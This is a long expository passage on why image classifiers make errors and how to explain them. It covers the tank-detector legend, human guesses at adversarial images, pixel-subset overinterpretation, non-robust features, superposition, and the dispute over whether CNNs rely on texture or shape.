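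Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus printed a version of the tank story in 1992 and called it a legend. The photographs with tanks were taken on a sunny day in their version, but on cloudy days in one that Eliezer Yudkowsky published in 2008. Either version explains the classifier's failure as well as the other, so readers have no reason to notice that the two contradict each other.

Nobody has traced the tank story to a report of an experiment. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled a talk, about half a century earlier, on a network that could detect tanks in a picture. He suggested from the audience that the picture with tanks was taken on a sunny day and the one without on a cloudy day, and that the network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. If his memory was right, the famous explanation may have begun as a guess by someone looking at the pictures. The guess would have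 been easy to test by evening out the brightness and running the network again, but there is no record that anyone did.

The story is believable partly because networks do sometimes learn accidental differences between sets of photographs. Many people have repeated it, but if they all heard it from one another, the repetition is not further evidence that it is true.

### Choosing the label without being told

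The best evidence for people's intuitions comes from experiments in which participants did not know the network's answer. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) used adversarial images, which are designed or altered to make a classifier give a wrong answer. They told participants that a machine had given surprising answers to some pictures and asked them to guess those answers.

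In the first experiment, 200 people saw 48 strange patterns that AlexNet had labelled as familiar objects, such as "bagel" and "pinwheel". For each pattern, they chose between the network's label and a label from one of the other patterns. They picked the network's label 74 percent of the time, and the majority favoured it for 45 of the 48 patterns. People might have done this by matching colours alone, so another group chose between the network's top two labels for each pattern, such as "bagel" and "pretzel" for a round golden blob. They still tended to prefer the top label.

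Zhou and Firestone found some agreement between people and machines in all eight of their experiments, including one with images that looked like television static and another with ordinary photographs misclassified because of a small disturbance in the corner. They concluded that human intuition may be "a surprisingly reliable guide" to how machines classify and misclassify images. They doubted that people could predict a machine's errors when the changes to a picture are too small to see.

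Hindsight can't account for these results, because the participants had to choose before they knew the answer. The task was easier in one way than the tasks used by Bos and colleagues and by Glasgow and colleagues. Participants in those studies had to predict whether the classifier would be wrong at all, while here they knew that the answer was surprising and could see the possible labels.

Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) reanalysed Zhou and Firestone's data in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* and reached a much less favourable conclusion. Zhou and Firestone had mainly reported how many people matched the network more often than chance. With 48 labels, someone who matches the network on only 2 of 48 patterns counts as agreeing with it, as does someone who matches on all 48. By this measure, about 45 percent of blindfolded people would agree with the network. Dujmović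 and colleagues therefore calculated the average percentage of answers that matched.

| Task | People above chance (%) | Average agreement (%) | Chance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns: network's label or a random one | 98 | 74 | 50 |
| Patterns: first or second choice | 91 | 62 | 50 |
| Patterns: guess the machine's label from 48 | 88 | 10 | 2 |
| Patterns: "What is this?", 48 labels | 90 | 10 | 2 |
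| Television static: match a label to one of 8 images | 81 | 29 | 12.5 |
| Altered digits | 89 | 16 | 11 |
| Photographs with a disturbed corner | 87 | 73 | 50 |
| Altered 3D objects | 83 | 60 | 50 |

People choosing from 48 labels matched the network on about 5 of the 48 patterns, which is well above chance, but none of the 335 participants in those two experiments matched it on even half. Much of the agreement came from a few patterns, including one labelled "chainlink fence" that does look like one. Agreement was at or below chance for 21 of the patterns.

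Dujmović and colleagues then tested whether people were using broad features, such as colour or curvature, to rule out unlikely labels. For example, the network had labelled one pattern with a bright orange curve "volcano". Participants could choose "volcano", "lighter", "missile" or "table lamp", all of which can go with such a curve. Across ten patterns with alternatives of this kind, people chose the network's label 28.5 percent of the time, when guessing would give 25 percent. With random alternatives, they chose it 49.8 percent of the time.

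The researchers chose the rivals by eye to make the task hard, so it is not surprising that people did badly. The more important result is that the network gave "volcano" a probability above 99 percent with all three rivals among its classes, which puts the logit of "volcano" at least 4.6 above each of theirs. The network must have separated "volcano" from "lighter" using something more specific than the feature that people would name.

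In another experiment, the researchers replaced patterns with others that the network had given the same labels with similar confidence. People agreed with the network well above chance on the patterns that looked most like the labelled object and below chance on those that looked least like it. The researchers had selected the patterns by asking other people which ones looked most and least like the object, which partly explains the result. But the result also shows that the network could label a pattern confidently even when it didn't visibly resemble the object.

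Another test used 20 patterns that ten networks classified with high agreement. Two networks chosen at random agreed on a pattern's label more than 90 percent of the time. When the rival labels shared visible features with the pattern, a network and a person agreed only about 10 percent of the time.

A person and a network may choose the same label for different reasons. The person may call the golden blob a bagel because it is round, while the network responds mostly to its colour or to a fine texture on its surface. Turning the blob blue without changing its shape would help to separate these possibilities. Different labels don't prove that the person and the network use different features, because they may give the same features different weights.

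People who had not heard the answer would surely choose "jaguar" over "French loaf" for the sofa, which would show that the resemblance does not depend on hindsight. They would probably do much worse at choosing among "jaguar", "leopard" and "cheetah", because many people call any such print "leopard".

### Can a false explanation be useful?

Scientists use many models that they know to be false. The ideal gas law, for example, treats gas molecules as points that do not attract one another. Will Fleisher argued in 2022 that simplified explanations of AI systems, like these models, can give people understanding without being strictly accurate. Emily Sullivan also defends such simplifications but wants researchers to separate successful ones from deceptive explanations.

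On this view, it may not matter much if "it was the spots" is false. But the gas law is useful because it correctly predicts measurements nobody has made yet, and physicists know roughly when it stops working. An explanation of a classifier's error should likewise predict new errors and point to a repair that works.

Networks A and B from the first section both label the sofa "jaguar", but A responds mainly to the print and B mainly to the outline and background. Suppose a researcher tests both on 100 photographs of leopard-print coats, bags and lampshades, and 100 of plain sofas with the same outline in similar rooms. A might label 60 of the leopard-print objects and 3 of the plain sofas as big cats, while B might label 4 and 55 (these numbers are invented). The spots explanation predicts A's errors well, but for B it predicts errors that mostly don't happen and misses most of the ones that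 do.

Retraining the network with many photographs of leopard-print sofas labelled "studio couch" would probably correct the error in A, but it might also correct it in B, because the new photographs would show B more sofas with the same outline. This repair would then seem to confirm a wrong explanation. It would be better to add leopard print to many kinds of objects other than sofas, with their correct labels. That should help A much more than B.

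An explanation can pass these tests without being strictly true. Suppose a third network responds to any dark blobs on a light brown background. "Leopard spots" would correctly predict its errors on coats and lampshades but miss its errors on chocolate chip cookies. The explanation is a reasonable simplification, and people could use it safely once they knew about the cookies. It works because, unlike the spots explanation of B, it is roughly right about what the network responds to, which makes it faithful enough for some purposes in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense.

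The tank story is worth retelling as a warning because it reminds researchers to check whether their photographs differ in lighting or background. It would be useful for this even if nobody had ever built the network, so its usefulness doesn't make it more likely that a real tank detector failed because of the weather.

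## Can a network rely on evidence that people cannot see?

Image classifiers can use evidence that people would not notice or could not describe. By contrast, the tank detector's supposed mistake is easy to understand because anyone can see that one set of photographs is brighter than another, and the spots on the sofa are just as visible. The two best-known experiments on this question are from 2019 and 2021. This section describes the later one first because it is easier to picture.

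### Labelling a picture from a few of its pixels

In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2021) measured how little of a picture a CNN needs to classify it. They trained three kinds of CNN on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels, or 1,024 in total.

Carter and colleagues used a method called backward selection, which starts with the whole photograph and the label the network gives it. The method hides one pixel by replacing it with the average value over all images, records how far the network's confidence in that label falls, and puts the pixel back. After trying every pixel, it permanently hides the one whose removal lowered confidence least, then repeats these steps with the remaining pixels. Carter and colleagues kept the last 5 percent of the pixels, about 51 per photograph, in their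 original places and colours.

They gave these nearly blank images to the same networks, which had been trained only on whole photographs. They also trained new networks on the reduced images alone. The table shows the percentage of test images that each network labelled correctly.

| Training and test images | ResNet20 | ResNet18 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained and tested on whole photographs | 92.5 | 95.2 | 93.7 |
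| Trained on whole photographs, tested on selected 5% | 92.5 | 94.8 | 93.3 |
| Trained on whole photographs, tested on random 5% | 10.0 | 10.1 | 10.0 |
| Trained and tested on selected 5% | 92.5 | 95.0 | 92.6 |
| Trained and tested on random 5% | 50.3 | 51.3 | 53.7 |

The first two rows are almost the same partly because the search kept whichever pixels preserved the network's classification. Still, it is surprising that so few pixels were enough. On average, the networks were even slightly more confident about the selected pixels than about the whole photographs.

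Carter and colleagues asked four people to label the same kind of image. They chose 100 photographs that the networks had labelled correctly with at least 99 percent confidence, and showed people 5 percent of the pixels, then 30 percent, then 50 percent. With 5 percent, people were right 19.2 percent of the time on average, compared with 10 percent for guessing and about 94 percent for people who see whole photographs. The researchers suggest that people beat chance because of colour, since a few blue pixels make an airplane, a ship or a bird more likely.

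Larger photographs gave similar results. Inception v3, a CNN trained on the standard list of 1,000 classes, needed on average only 9.1 percent of the image to reach 90 percent confidence. Some of these subsets contain things people can name. The pixels for a pizza mostly showed the edge of the plate and the table, those for a giant panda included bamboo, and those for a traffic light were in the sky.

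Carter and colleagues use the term "overinterpretation" for cases where a classifier finds strong evidence for a class in parts of an image that mean nothing to people.

### Are these patterns real?

Networks are often overconfident about strange inputs, so the selected pixels might exploit a quirk of one network. To test this, Carter and colleagues trained new networks on these pixels. If the pixels contained nothing useful about the classes, the new networks should have learned little. They did about as well as networks trained on whole photographs, and much better than those trained on random pixels. The result held when one type of network selected the pixels and another type learned from them. The researchers concluded that the selected pixels are valid statistical patterns in the dataset, which help to predict the class of new photographs from the same source.

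This argument has a gap because the selection of pixels may itself reveal the label. The network that selected them had seen the whole photograph, even for the test images. If it tended to keep pixels near the top for ships and near the middle for frogs, a new network could learn these positions and ignore the colours. The positions of random pixels carry no information about the label, so the comparison with them does not rule out this possibility.

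The selection also depends heavily on the network. One copy of ResNet18 labelled its own subsets with 94.8 percent accuracy, but a second copy, trained on the same whole photographs from a different random start, was only 25.8 percent accurate on them. Carter and colleagues take this to mean that the photographs contain many patterns that predict the class and that each network learns to use some of them. If so, two networks with the same design and training data could make the same error for different reasons.

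### Newer networks

The networks in the 2021 study were already a few years old. Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025), in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, ran a similar test on 15 classifiers, including recent CNNs and vision transformers, the largest with more than a billion parameters. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and combines information from all of them at every layer. For each of 1,000 photographs, a search program ranked the pixels by their influence on the label, then added them to a blank image in that order until the classifier gave the original label again.

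| Family | Average share of the image needed (%) |
|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-V2 (recent CNNs) | 5–8 |
| EVA (large vision transformers) | 5–7 |
| ViT (vision transformers) | 10–16 |
| ResNet (older CNNs) | 13–14 |
| Inception (older CNNs) | 23–25 |

The newer and larger networks can also label a picture from a small part of it, and several need less of the picture than the older ones do. This may not mean they use less of a normal photograph. A mostly blank image is unlike anything in ordinary training, and a network that handles blank areas well will keep the same label as more of the picture is blanked out.

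The size of the subset also depends on the search method. Both studies tested Inception v3. Kelly and colleagues found that it needed 24 percent of the image just to keep its top label, while Carter and colleagues got it to 90 percent confidence with 9.1 percent. The studies used different photographs, but a gap this large suggests that Kelly and colleagues' later search often missed smaller subsets.

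Carter and colleagues found that misclassified images had smaller sufficient subsets than correctly classified ones, but Kelly and colleagues found that the subsets were larger for misclassified images, by about 2.6 percent of the image area. Subset size is therefore not yet a reliable sign that a network has misclassified an image.

Kelly and colleagues give the example of a grey fox that all the best networks labelled "hyena". The pixels that were enough for "hyena" came from the middle and rear of the body but not the tail, which has a black stripe and helps people recognise the species. But a search for pixels that support "hyena" would probably leave out a fox's tail even if the networks had detected it. Testing whether they had would require hiding the tail and checking whether the logit of "grey fox" fell.

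### Learning from pictures with the wrong labels

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) avoids the problem of the selected pixels by testing new networks on ordinary, complete photographs. It starts from adversarial examples, which here are normal photographs with tiny pixel changes, calculated from a network's weights to make that network give a wrong label. Unlike many of the strange patterns that Zhou and Firestone showed people, these pictures still look normal.

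Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function that turns an image into a number, such as how furry the image is. Take a task with two classes, and let y be +1 for one class and −1 for the other. If f(x) is the value of the feature for image x, the feature is useful when

average of y × f(x) > 0

A useful feature is robust if the average of y × f(x) stays above zero even when someone makes the worst possible small change to every image. A feature that is useful but not robust is called a non-robust feature. As an invented example, suppose the average is 0.3 and a tiny change to each image can lower y × f(x) by 0.5. The feature helps with normal photographs, but an attacker can push the average to −0.2, which means the feature points to the wrong class on average.

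To see whether such features are enough to learn from, the researchers built a new training set:

1. They took a training photograph, such as a cat, and picked another class for it, such as "deer".
2. They made a tiny change to the pixels so that an ordinary trained network labelled the photograph "deer".
3. They stored the changed photograph with the label "deer", although it still looked like a cat.
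4. They did the same for the rest of the training photographs, trained a new network on the result, and tested it on unchanged photographs with their correct labels.

In one version of the experiment, the researchers picked the new class at random. In the other, they used a fixed rule that relabeled every cat as "deer" and every deer as "dog". They ran both versions on CIFAR-10 and on Restricted ImageNet, which merges some ImageNet classes into a few broad ones.

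| Training set | CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) | Restricted ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Changed photographs, random new class | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Changed photographs, fixed new class | 43.7 | 64.4 |

To a person, nearly every label in the changed sets looks wrong. The fixed rule gives the more striking result because the visible content misleads the new network. If the network had learned only what a person can see, it would have labeled every real cat a "deer" and scored close to zero. It scored 43.7 percent, so the tiny changes must have contained information that also distinguishes real cats from real deer.

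The random version is a slightly less clean test, because Ilyas and colleagues cite work by Gabriel Goh showing that its changes also carry a little visible information about the new class, which accounts for a small part of the accuracy. This cannot explain the result with the fixed rule, where the visible features mostly suggest the wrong class.

Not every adversarial example uses features of this kind. Ilyas and colleagues mention some that Preetum Nakkiran built so that a new network could learn nothing useful from them. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) calls such examples adversarial bugs, because they depend on blind spots in one trained network. To identify them, the researchers trained four more copies of the network from different random starts and checked whether the change to an image affected those copies too. They also altered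 adversarial images with the random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes used in training. About 95 percent of ordinary adversarial images kept their wrong label, but about 86 percent of those built not to affect other copies returned to the correct label.

### What this means for explaining an error

A feature can help predict the class and influence the network's output even if no human description of the picture would mention it. An explanation that mentions only visible features can therefore leave out the cause. Ilyas and colleagues also argue that as long as models rely on such features, we cannot expect explanations to be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. That seems too strong for single errors, because some may still come mostly from something visible. Carter and colleagues similarly argue that a tool designed to produce sensible-looking explanations could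 obscure the evidence a network uses.

None of this shows that hidden evidence caused any particular error. The accuracy figures are measured across thousands of images, and the photograph of the leopard-print sofa had not been adversarially altered. CaffeNet may well use non-robust features in general and still have labeled the sofa "jaguar" because of the spots.

Even a search on the sofa itself could mislead. Suppose the full photograph gives a margin of 3 for "jaguar" over "studio couch", and backward selection finds a few hundred scattered pixels that give a margin of 4 (invented numbers again). This shows that the pixels are enough to produce the error when everything else is blank. If we hide only those pixels in the full photograph and the margin falls to 2.8, they made little difference, and the print may be the main cause of the error. If the margin falls to −1, the pixels mattered,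 and the explanation "it was the spots" leaves out something important.

### Many features in the same units

A rival explanation is that the weakness comes from how networks store features. A layer with 500 units can represent far more than 500 features if each feature corresponds to a pattern of activation across many units, but these patterns then have to overlap. This is called superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reported that small networks became easier to attack as they stored more features, but left open how far this explains adversarial examples in practice.

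When the network reads off the strength of one feature, it also picks up some of the others:

apparent strength = true strength + sum of (strength of each other feature × its overlap with this one)

Suppose a feature for rosettes overlaps by 0.1 with each of 60 unrelated features. An ordinary photograph activates two of those at a strength of 1, which adds 0.2 to the apparent strength of rosettes. The network subtracts a constant of 0.3 and sets negative totals to zero, so this does no harm. An attacker who raises all 60 features by just 0.1 adds another 60 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.6, which brings the total to 0.8. After the subtraction, the network behaves as though it had detected rosettes at a strength of 0.5, although the picture contains none. (These numbers are invented too.)

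Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units, may be the main cause of adversarial examples. They trained small networks to compress 100 input features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. Such a network can store more features when most of them are absent from most inputs, so the researchers could control superposition by changing how often features occurred. More superposition generally made the networks easier to attack. Conversely, adversarial training, in which a network also trains on attacked inputs with the right answers, reduced superposition.

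For ResNet18, a real image classifier, Gorton and Lewis could test only the second direction, and only indirectly. They used sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to rebuild a layer's activations from a few features at a time. The rebuilding worked better for versions that were harder to attack, which they take as a sign of less superposition. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that other differences between the networks could also improve the rebuilding.

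*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) found more mixed results with a different measure. It used sparse autoencoders to estimate how many features a layer effectively represents. Adversarial training reduced this number in small networks with hard tasks but increased it in larger networks with easy tasks. In ResNet-18, the number fell by up to half in the early layers and rose as much as fourfold in the deep ones. If superposition alone explained adversarial vulnerability, adversarial training should always reduce the number. Both studies depend on how well the autoencoders recover a network's real features, which nobody can check directly.

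The clearest evidence that superposition can cause the problem comes from Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. They built small classifiers with fewer units than classes, so the classes had to overlap. In such a network, one can calculate exactly which small change to the input raises the margin most. The attacks they found by computer search pointed in almost the same direction as that change (similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is identical). When they gave the network as many units as classes, the overlap disappeared and all 1,000 attacks failed.

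Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers on photographs, with a narrow layer just before the output. When this layer had two units for ten classes, the overlap between classes predicted very well how an attack would change the scores of other classes (correlation 0.89). For example, an attack that turned "truck" into "car" also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". With ten units for ten classes, the correlation was only 0.16, yet attacks still succeeded. Overlap in the last layer cannot explain much about those attacks, though features may also overlap in earlier layers. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, but they have not shown that it is necessary.

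### Telling the two accounts apart

Both accounts may be right, since one concerns which patterns in the data predict the class and the other concerns how a network stores them. Elimadi (2026) tried to combine them in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, using a small network with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones. Adversarial training made the network drop exactly the 70 weak features, which reduced superposition because the network had fewer features to store. However, Elimadi made the weak features 30 times smaller than the strong ones, so an attack could easily overwhelm them, and real photographs may not divide so clearly into strong and weak features.

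Several well-known results fit both accounts. Gorton and Lewis can explain the relabelling experiment by saying that an attack activates many useful features at once, which a new network can learn from. Both accounts can also explain why attacks on one network can fool others. Ilyas and colleagues attribute this to networks learning the same non-robust features, but Stevinson and colleagues found that it also happens when networks arrange their overlapping features in the same way. In their small classifiers, the share of attacks that carried over rose from 5 to 98 percent as the arrangements became more alike.

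A better test would reduce the overlap between features in a real image classifier while keeping the training photographs and the accuracy the same. The network should remain easy to attack if it still uses brittle patterns in the photographs, but most attacks should fail if overlap was the main cause. Results from the small classifiers with enough units cannot settle this question, because their artificial data contained no brittle patterns for an attacker to use. Gorton and Lewis say they have no way to control overlap in real models. Bereska and colleagues suggest trying network designs that reduce it and measuring how easy those networks are to attack.

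Researchers could also examine one attack at a time. If a change makes a network label an image "jaguar" by using a non-robust feature, the activations it raises should also be higher for ordinary photographs of jaguars than for other photographs. If the change works through superposition, many of those activations should belong to unrelated features, each adding a little to the jaguar logit. In that case, no single pattern in the picture would explain the label, not even a pattern people have no name for. This seems less likely for the unaltered sofa photograph than for an adversarial image, because an ordinary photograph should activate few enough features to keep the interference between them small.

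## Is "the network goes by texture" a correct explanation?

Many researchers once thought that CNNs recognise objects by building up their shapes. Early layers detect edges, later layers combine edges into parts such as wheels, and the last layers combine the parts into a car. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) called this the shape hypothesis and proposed a texture hypothesis instead, in which an object's surface pattern matters more to the network than its overall shape. Khurshudov had guessed much the same about the leopard-print sofa but had not tested it. Experiments published from 2018 onwards seemed to support the guess, and "the network goes by texture" became a common explanation of strange errors, but other researchers later began to doubt the experiments.

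### Objects with the wrong surface

In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) filled the silhouettes of 40 objects with the surfaces of different objects. A teapot had the dimples of a golf ball, a camel had zebra stripes and an airplane had the fur of an otter. People could easily name all the shapes. VGG-19, a CNN with 19 layers, gave the shape's label as its top answer for only 5 of the 40 pictures and the surface's label for 4. Its answers for the other 31 matched neither, such as "hatchet" for the furry airplane.

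The researchers also compared the probabilities of the two labels for each picture. The surface's label was more probable for 23 pictures and the shape's label for 17. The shape's label was more probable for 14 of the 20 artifacts but only 3 of the 20 animals. Baker and colleagues suggest that a network may learn to give texture less weight for artifacts, because a sofa can have any pattern while a leopard's fur varies little. If CaffeNet had learned this too, a spotted print could raise its logit for "jaguar" and have little effect on its logit for "studio couch".

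*Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, a follow-up by the same group, summarizes this experiment by saying that the networks went by texture when texture and shape conflicted. The original counts support only a weaker claim.

Other pictures in the 2018 study had no misleading surface. Neither VGG-19 nor AlexNet gave the correct top label for any of 40 outline drawings. VGG-19 did better with solid black silhouettes, and its top five answers included the correct label for 20 out of 40. For a silhouette of a bear drawn mostly with straight lines, its top answers included "warplane", "stretcher" and "studio couch", which have straight edges but look nothing like a bear overall.

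Baker and colleagues then took six silhouettes that VGG-19 had classified correctly and rearranged their parts. The correct label stayed among the network's top five for five of the six, although people who saw the rearranged silhouettes for one second could name them only 23 percent of the time. When the researchers kept the overall shape but gave it a sawtooth edge, the network failed and people had no difficulty. They concluded that the networks used small pieces of contour but not the shape of the whole object. Six silhouettes is a small sample, but a plain black silhouette has no surface pattern, so texture cannot explain how the network classified these pictures.

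### A cat with the skin of an elephant

Networks often do badly on silhouettes and line drawings simply because these look so unlike their training photographs. Geirhos and colleagues tried to avoid this problem with style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. They used 160 photographs of objects and 48 of textures, in 16 everyday categories such as cat, clock and truck, to make 1,280 pictures with conflicting shape and texture. All four networks in the study had classified the original pictures correctly. In one example, ResNet-50 gave a cat with elephant skin a 64 percent probability of being an Indian elephant.

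Ten people and the four networks sorted the pictures into the 16 categories. The researchers then calculated

shape share = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

| | Shape share (%) | Texture share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9 | 4.1 |
| AlexNet | 42.9 | 57.1 |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2 | 68.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1 | 77.9 |
| VGG-16 | 17.2 | 82.8 |

The difference between people and networks is large. But AlexNet, which CaffeNet closely copies, favoured texture the least of the networks, and its answers were not far from an even split between shape and texture. The formula also leaves out every answer that matched neither. Geirhos and colleagues note that a substantial fraction of the pictures seemed hard for both people and networks to recognise.

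They also repainted the photographs of ImageNet, the collection behind the standard list of 1,000 classes, in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that surface patterns no longer helped to predict the class. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures had a shape share of 81 percent, compared with 22 percent for one trained on the original photographs. The preference for texture therefore came from the training pictures, and the network's design, which Khurshudov had partly blamed, did not make it unavoidable. The retrained network was less accurate on ordinary photographs, at 60 percent compared with 76, so texture is evidently useful for classifying them.

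### Adding up votes from small patches

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, tested how well a network could do with local evidence alone. They modified ResNet-50 so that its last convolutional layer could respond only to small square patches, 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide, in a picture 224 pixels wide. The new network, called BagNet, calculates a score for every class from each patch and averages the scores:

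logit of a class = (score from patch 1 + score from patch 2 + … + score from patch n) / n

This average does not depend on where the patches are in the image. Five separate wheels with no frame would therefore count as stronger evidence for a bicycle than a normal photograph of a bicycle. Even so, with patches 17 pixels wide, BagNet's top five classes included the correct one for 80.5 percent of ImageNet photographs, about the same as AlexNet's. With patches 33 pixels wide, the figure was 87.6 percent.

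This design makes individual errors unusually easy to explain, because the margin is also an average over patches. BagNet labelled a photograph of a cleaver "Granny Smith" (a green apple), and the patches that contributed most showed the edges of pieces of green cucumber. It labelled a photograph of a miniskirt "book jacket" because of some lettering. A person might have guessed both causes from the photographs, and the patch scores confirm them. VGG-16 misclassified the same photographs, but its logits don't split up by patch, so we can't assume that the cucumber and the lettering caused its errors too.

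Many of the patches BagNet relied on do not show texture. It often recognised a tench, a kind of fish, by the fingers of the person holding it. Fingers and letters are small shapes, so BagNet shows that a network can reach good accuracy using local evidence, but not that it can do so using texture alone.

It also doesn't follow that ordinary networks work this way. Brendel and Bethge tested this by masking patches of a picture one at a time, then all together. If a network only adds up local evidence, masking the patches together should change the logit by the sum of the separate changes. This was close to true for VGG-16 when the masked patches were more than about 30 pixels apart. Deeper networks deviated more from this sum, which suggests that they combine information from distant parts of the picture. Brendel and Bethge concluded that many networks follow a patch-voting strategy "at least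 in part".

The writer David Chapman (2025) cites all three studies, along with the work on overinterpretation by Carter and colleagues. In his view, image networks get their power from checking in parallel for "a vast number of simple, shallow patterns". This describes BagNet almost literally, and it fits the evidence better than "texture" because it covers fur, cucumber edges, letters and fingers. It describes the deeper networks less completely, because in them the effect of one part of a picture depends more on the other parts. It is also so broad that it would fit almost any error. If CaffeNet had responded to the sofa's cushions or the wall behind it, those would be simple, shallow patterns too.

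### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that testing a network on pictures where two cues conflict does not show how much it relies on either cue. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cat's shape adds 5 to a network's logit for "cat" and its fur adds 6. In a picture of a cat with elephant skin, the shape adds 5 to "cat" and the skin adds 6 to "elephant", so the network classifies the picture as an elephant and counts as biased towards texture. But if we removed the fur from an ordinary photograph of a cat, and no other class got more than 4, the network would still classify it as a cat. A small difference between the cues could therefore decide every conflict picture in favour of texture, even if the network could classify ordinary photographs without it.

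The conflict pictures may also have favoured texture in other ways. The texture sources contained colours and pieces of shape. The one for "bottle", for example, showed many bottles side by side. Style transfer spread the texture over the background as well as the object, so there was more of it for the network to detect. People, meanwhile, answered by clicking on icons that showed the outline of each category, which may have drawn their attention to shape.

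Burgert and colleagues therefore took 800 ordinary photographs from the same 16 categories and suppressed one cue at a time. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths fine detail but keeps strong edges, and removed colour by converting the photographs to greyscale. They disrupted shape by cutting each photograph into squares and shuffling them. A 3 by 3 grid breaks up the overall outline but keeps many of the parts, while a 6 by 6 grid breaks up the parts as well. Twenty people and 12 networks classified the results. The table shows how much of their original accuracy some of them kept.

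| | 3 × 3 shuffle (%) | 6 × 6 shuffle (%) | Texture reduced (%) | Colour removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |
| ConvNeXt V2 (recent CNN) | 95 | 65 | 93 | 97 |
| ViT (vision transformer) | 93 | 64 | 92 | 98 |
| CLIP (vision transformer) | 96 | 76 | 95 | 98 |

The fine shuffle did by far the most damage to the ResNet-50 with basic training, so Burgert and colleagues concluded that CNNs rely mainly on local shape. Modern training greatly reduced this reliance without changing the network's design. The ordinary vision transformer did about as well as the better-trained ResNet-50, which goes against the idea that transformers naturally rely more on shape. CLIP, which learned from pictures paired with text, came closest to people. But some newer CNNs still depended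 heavily on local shape, including EfficientNet, which kept only 24 percent of its accuracy after the fine shuffle.

The results also varied with the type of image. Networks trained on medical images relied more on colour, although this differed between datasets and could not apply to greyscale chest images. Networks trained on remote sensing images, which show the ground from above, relied most on texture. This may be because fields and residential areas look more like repeated patterns than objects with an outline.

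The comparison between shape and texture is not quite fair, however, because the treatments differed in strength. By the researchers' measures, smoothing left about 52 percent of the texture, while the fine shuffle left only about 18 percent of the shape. Texture might have seemed more important if they had removed more of it. Shuffling also creates straight lines where the squares meet. When the researchers drew the lines from an 8 by 8 shuffle on an otherwise intact photograph, the basic ResNet-50's accuracy fell to 54 percent, compared with 7 percent for the shuffle itself. The lines alone therefore hurt this network substantially, though they do not account for the whole effect.

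A patch-voting network would probably do badly on the shuffled pictures too. The squares in a 6 by 6 grid are about 37 pixels wide, so nearly every 33-pixel-wide patch would cross a cut. The experiment therefore fits Brendel and Bethge's account about as well as it fits the idea that the network recognises separate parts of objects.

### Is a jaguar's rosette a texture or a shape?

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "texture". Geirhos and colleagues use it for any region whose statistics stay the same from place to place, so a single bottle is a shape but a wall of bottles is a texture. By this definition, the print on the sofa is a texture. Burgert and colleagues' definition also includes repeated patterns, but their filter mainly removes fine detail. It would smooth the weave of the fabric and leave large, high-contrast rosettes fairly clear. If a network still answered "jaguar"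 after filtering, the answer would count in their test as evidence against reliance on texture, although most people would say that the network had responded to the print.

The general result also has exceptions. Burgert and colleagues checked all 1,000 ImageNet classes individually and found that the network relied more on local shape than on texture for 88 percent of them. It relied unusually little on local shape for some classes, including zebra, corn and guacamole. The same might be true for jaguars, since they also have a distinctive coat, but we can't tell from the average across classes.

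Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) further criticised the conflict pictures in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*. They asked 88 people to identify shapes and textures in these pictures and in a new set. On a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, people scored 0.73 for shapes in the conflict pictures but only 0.29 for textures. CNNs also did poorly on the conflict pictures, identifying the shape 4 percent of the time and the texture 21 percent when all their usual classes were allowed. Counting only a small set of permitted labels raised these figures to 20 and 30 percent, partly because it ignored the networks' actual top answers.

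They also object to using shares, because a network that identifies 8 percent of shapes and 2 percent of textures has the same shape share, 80 percent, as one that identifies 80 percent of shapes and 20 percent of textures. They make the same objection to Burgert and colleagues, whose tests, they add, do not fully account for low-level texture.

The new test presents shape and texture in separate pictures. It has ten classes that people recognise mainly by shape, such as hourglass, and ten mainly by texture, such as brain coral. A network scores 1 for a picture if it ranks the correct label first among all its classes, 1/2 if it ranks it second, and so on. Kim and colleagues report the average scores, which show how well the network uses each cue, alongside the shares. ResNet-50's texture share was 0.49 on the new test, compared with 0.77 on the conflict pictures.

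This agrees with Burgert and colleagues that the original experiment exaggerated the role of texture. But Kim and colleagues chose classes and pictures that made both cues easy to recognise, which would tend to bring the share closer to one half. The test also used different classes for shape and texture, so it can't show how much a jaguar's outline matters compared with its coat.

### Photographs that mislead networks

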